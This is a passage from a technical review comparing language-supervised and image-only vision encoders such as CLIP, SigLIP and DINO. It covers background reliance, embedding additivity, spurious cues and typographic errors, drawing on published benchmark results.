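| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 57.8 (BLIP) |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 54.8 | 58.8 (BLIP) |
| YFCC, 500,000 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.8 | – |

COCO's captions describe what is in the picture because the annotators were instructed to do that. YFCC's captions are whatever people called their own photographs, and they often don't mention what is visible. With 100,000 images, models trained with YFCC's captions scored 21 points lower than models trained on images alone. Replacing those captions with descriptions generated by BLIP closed nearly all of the gap.

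Inconsistent and incomplete captions also lower accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues wrote artificial captions for COCO images from their object labels. Training on captions that listed every object under a fixed name gave 59.2% accuracy, while training on captions that used random synonyms and left out some objects gave 56.6%.

Enough data can make up for poor captions. With 500,000 YFCC images, CLIP outperformed SimCLR by 3.4 points, and SimCLR had not improved with the extra images. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that a caption can help more than any number of additional images.

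These results weakly suggest that captions also affect how much of the background an encoder keeps. COCO's annotators described only the important parts of each scene, and CLIP trained with one caption per image was slightly worse than SimCLR at recognising types of scene (50.8% against 51.9%), although it did better on most of the object tasks. This would fit the theory that embeddings keep what captions describe, but the gap is small, and CLIP trained with five captions per image scored 54.9%.

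### Newer comparisons on the same web images

Image-only methods have since caught up on many tests. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images, with the same ViT-B/16 architecture and 20 passes through the data. The publicly released versions are much less closely matched, since CLIP took about 73,000 GPU hours to train and DINO about 1,000. In the matched versions, linear probes scored 65.8% on ImageNet for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. Both lost about 13 points on ImageNetV2, so captions made no difference to robustness on this measure.

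In tests by Liu and colleagues, a linear probe on OpenAI's released CLIP lost 10.6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP's zero-shot classifiers lose about 6. Part of the apparent benefit of captions may therefore come from not fitting a classifier to ImageNet's training set.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the comparison at a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, training CLIP and DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on the same 2 billion images at sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They connected each frozen encoder to a language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. CLIP stopped improving at around 3 billion parameters, but DINOv2 kept improving and had the higher average from 5 billion upwards. The idea that no number of images can replace captions therefore held for SimCLR at the scale Santurkar and colleagues tested,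 but it does not hold for image-only training in general.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar result for ObjectNet, the test with random backgrounds. With linear probes trained on ImageNet, DINOv3 beat SigLIP 2 and came close to PE, the best of the language-supervised encoders. The models were trained on different images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions, but it shows that a model can reach this accuracy without them.

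### Backgrounds under a single protocol

None of these studies reports worst-group accuracy. No published study seems to compare language-supervised, supervised and self-supervised encoders on Waterbirds or CelebA under one protocol, let alone after training them all on the same images. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), which tests 42 models, comes closest.

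They first marked which region of each ImageNet photograph belongs to the object, using a trained network's feature maps and the judgements of crowd workers. Then they measured each model's accuracy twice, once with random noise added outside the object ($a_C$) and once with noise on the object itself ($a_S$). A model that relies on the object should do well in the first test and badly in the second. They summarise the two in a score called relative core sensitivity:

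$$
\text{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_C+a_S}{2}
$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap for a given average. A ResNet-50 with accuracies of 52% and 12% has an average of 32%, so its score is 0.40/0.64, or about 0.62. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. Zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest scores.

I'd put little weight on CLIP's poor position in this ranking, because the score mixes reliance on the background with tolerance of noise. A model that ignores backgrounds completely and can usually recognise an object through the noise might score 80% with noise on the background and 70% with noise on the object, which gives an RCS of only 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. Singla and colleagues designed the denominator to correct for noise tolerance, but it doesn't do so in this example. The comparison also doesn't hold the images, the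 label space or the classifier fixed.

### Linear additivity

Language-supervised encoders might still arrange the background differently, in a way that makes it easier to remove. Zaazou and Thomas tested how nearly the embedding of a scene equals the sum of the embeddings of its parts. They pasted objects from COCO onto backgrounds from Places to make 300,000 scenes, and embedded each object ($v_a$), each background ($v_b$) and each combined scene ($v_{ab}$) as vectors of length one. The linear additivity score is

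$$
S=\cos(v_{ab},\,v_a+v_b)
$$

and a score of 1 means that the scene's embedding points exactly along the sum. These are the averages for two sizes of vision transformer:

| Encoder | Training | Base size | Large size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-21k | Class labels | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| MAE | Images only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
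| ImageNet-1k | Class labels | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The language-supervised encoders score highest at both sizes, and CLIP also scores highest among the ConvNeXt models. Zaazou and Thomas infer that these encoders represent the object and background as separate components and still encode the background strongly.

The score alone can't establish either point. If $p$ is the cosine similarity between the scene and the object, $q$ the similarity between the scene and the background, and $r$ the similarity between the object and the background, then

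$$
S=\frac{p+q}{\sqrt{2+2r}}
$$

Three invented encoders show how different situations can produce a high score.

| Invented encoder | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines object and background equally | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Ignores the background of a scene | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| Gives any two images a similarity of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 |

CLIP's 0.82 is as consistent with an encoder that ignores backgrounds as with one that adds them in. It is also consistent with an encoder whose embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, and Zaazou and Thomas note that natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the embedding space. Subtracting the average embedding first would remove that effect, and reporting $p$ and $q$ separately would show how much of each part remains. Their other experiment provides better evidence that CLIP encodes the background,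 because swapping the scenery behind the same birds moved the average embedding a long way.

If additivity held exactly, a forest background would add the same amount to a linear classifier's score whether the bird was a duck or a sparrow, so a single correction would work for every bird.

So far, more additive encoders have not proved easier to correct. When Zaazou and Thomas retrained the CLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders to ignore backgrounds, zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 51.3% to 72.1% for CLIP but only from 50.9% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2, the more additive of the two. A misplaced threshold may explain SigLIP 2's smaller gain, since probes on the two retrained encoders did about equally well. Group-balanced probes also work about as well on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds as on CLIP, so correction doesn't seem to require high additivity.

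*SwordBench* tests separability more directly. It finds a direction in the embedding for a given concept, such as a smile, and measures how well position along that direction identifies images with the concept. On CelebA and a set of skin photographs, linear classifiers identified concepts as well as non-linear ones did, both for DINOv2 and for the language-supervised encoders. Features can therefore be read out linearly from models trained without captions too.

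The benchmark also removes each direction from the embeddings and measures how much performance on another task drops. SigLIP did best overall, matching or beating CLIP and DINOv2 on both datasets. Language supervision can't fully explain this result, because CLIP was also trained with it and has a larger encoder.

The method used to find an attribute's direction strongly affects how much accuracy is lost when the attribute is removed. With DINOv2 on CelebA, the task was to classify gender after removing one of 39 other attributes. Accuracy on people without the attribute fell by an average of 0.02 points when the direction came from a linear support vector machine, but by 15.3 points when it was the difference between the average embeddings of people with and without the attribute. The second method also captures whatever else differs between the two groups, which on CelebA often includes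 gender.

### The case for cleaner core features

The best evidence that captions improve the representation of the object itself comes from the matched models of Liu and colleagues. CLIP and DINO performed equally well on ImageNet, but CLIP was much better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and the 200 bird species in CUB (52.3% against 43.0%), the dataset that supplies the birds in Waterbirds. Captions often name the species or car model, so training on them favors learning fine distinctions.

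Captions don't help with every fine distinction, since DINO was two points better on flowers. The natural backgrounds in the bird photographs are a more serious problem. Species live in different habitats, so an encoder could gain accuracy on CUB by representing marshes and forests better. Some of the gain on cars could also come from reading the badges. Repeating the probes on birds cut out from their backgrounds would show how much of the advantage comes from representing the birds themselves, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

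In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find out what drives CLIP's predictions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a short list of more interpretable components. For each ImageNet class, they looked for images of something else that CLIP confidently matched to the class, and in which one component contributed far more than it usually does for real members of the class. They found over 220 failures involving ambiguous words, compound nouns, text in the picture or spurious visual cues.

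Researchers measured how often a classifier ranked a real member of a class above a distractor. On spurious visual cues, classifiers built from CLIP's text prompts did better than linear classifiers trained on labelled images.

The linear classifiers used CLIP's own image embeddings, so this test compares classifiers on the same encoder rather than CLIP with models trained without language. The result suggests that prompts can avoid shortcuts that a labelled dataset would teach, but it doesn't show whether training on captions produced an encoder with fewer spurious correlations. The distractors for spurious cues also included 50 known ImageNet artefacts. ImageNet presumably supplied the labels for the linear classifiers, so the test was harder on them.

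In a medical example from the same paper, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. The classifier learned from the labelled dataset to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Adding red to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. Retraining it with random variation along the "red" direction reduced the drop from about 21 points to 5.

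### The case for different shortcuts

CLIP also makes mistakes that a classifier trained on numbered categories would have little reason to make. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. These typographic errors follow from the training task. Web pictures often contain words that also appear in their captions, such as the name on a product's packaging, so recognising the word helps CLIP match the picture to its caption, whatever object the word is on.

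The matched models support this explanation. Liu and colleagues compared embeddings of images that each showed a different letter or digit. The average similarity was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, so CLIP distinguished the characters more sharply. On questions that required reading text in a picture, a language model scored 47.5% when connected to CLIP and 40.0% when connected to DINO. Both models had the same architecture and training images, so the captions are the likely cause of the difference.

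Models can also become sensitive to text in images without training on captions. The image-only models that Fan and colleagues trained nearly closed the gap on reading text and charts after seeing 8 billion images, and they improved further when a larger share of their training images contained text. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports that image-only transformers also learn how written words relate in meaning. But a model that recognises a word makes a typographic error only if its classifier links that word to a category. CLIP's prompts provide this link without further training.

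*SwordBench* tests for this problem by overlaying photographs with faint text, using the combinations that do the most harm, such as "husky" on a cat. DINOv2 was robust to these watermarks. For SigLIP, removing a single well-chosen direction from the embeddings restored about 96% of the accuracy lost on the cats and 85% on goldfish marked "church". The same approach restored less than 20% of the accuracy lost to shot noise and glass blur, two kinds of image corruption. Written words therefore appear to be a shortcut that is unusually easy to separate from the rest of the embedding, at least when matching pictures with and without the text are available for finding the direction.

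Dreyer and colleagues also found that text prompts did significantly worse than linear classifiers on pictures containing writing. Both used the same embeddings, so the image encoder had kept enough information to avoid many of these errors. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the distractors came from confident mistakes made with prompts. Larger CLIP models and prompts that began with a phrase such as "an image of" did better.

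Errors caused by ambiguous words are harder to attribute to the image encoder. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and a prompt with only that word has the same embedding for both meanings, so a photograph of a building site can match a class meant for the bird. A classifier trained on labelled photographs of the bird doesn't have this problem, because the label is just a number and the photographs determine what it means. Prompt templates helped less with ambiguous words than with text in pictures, because "an image of a crane" is as ambiguous as "crane".
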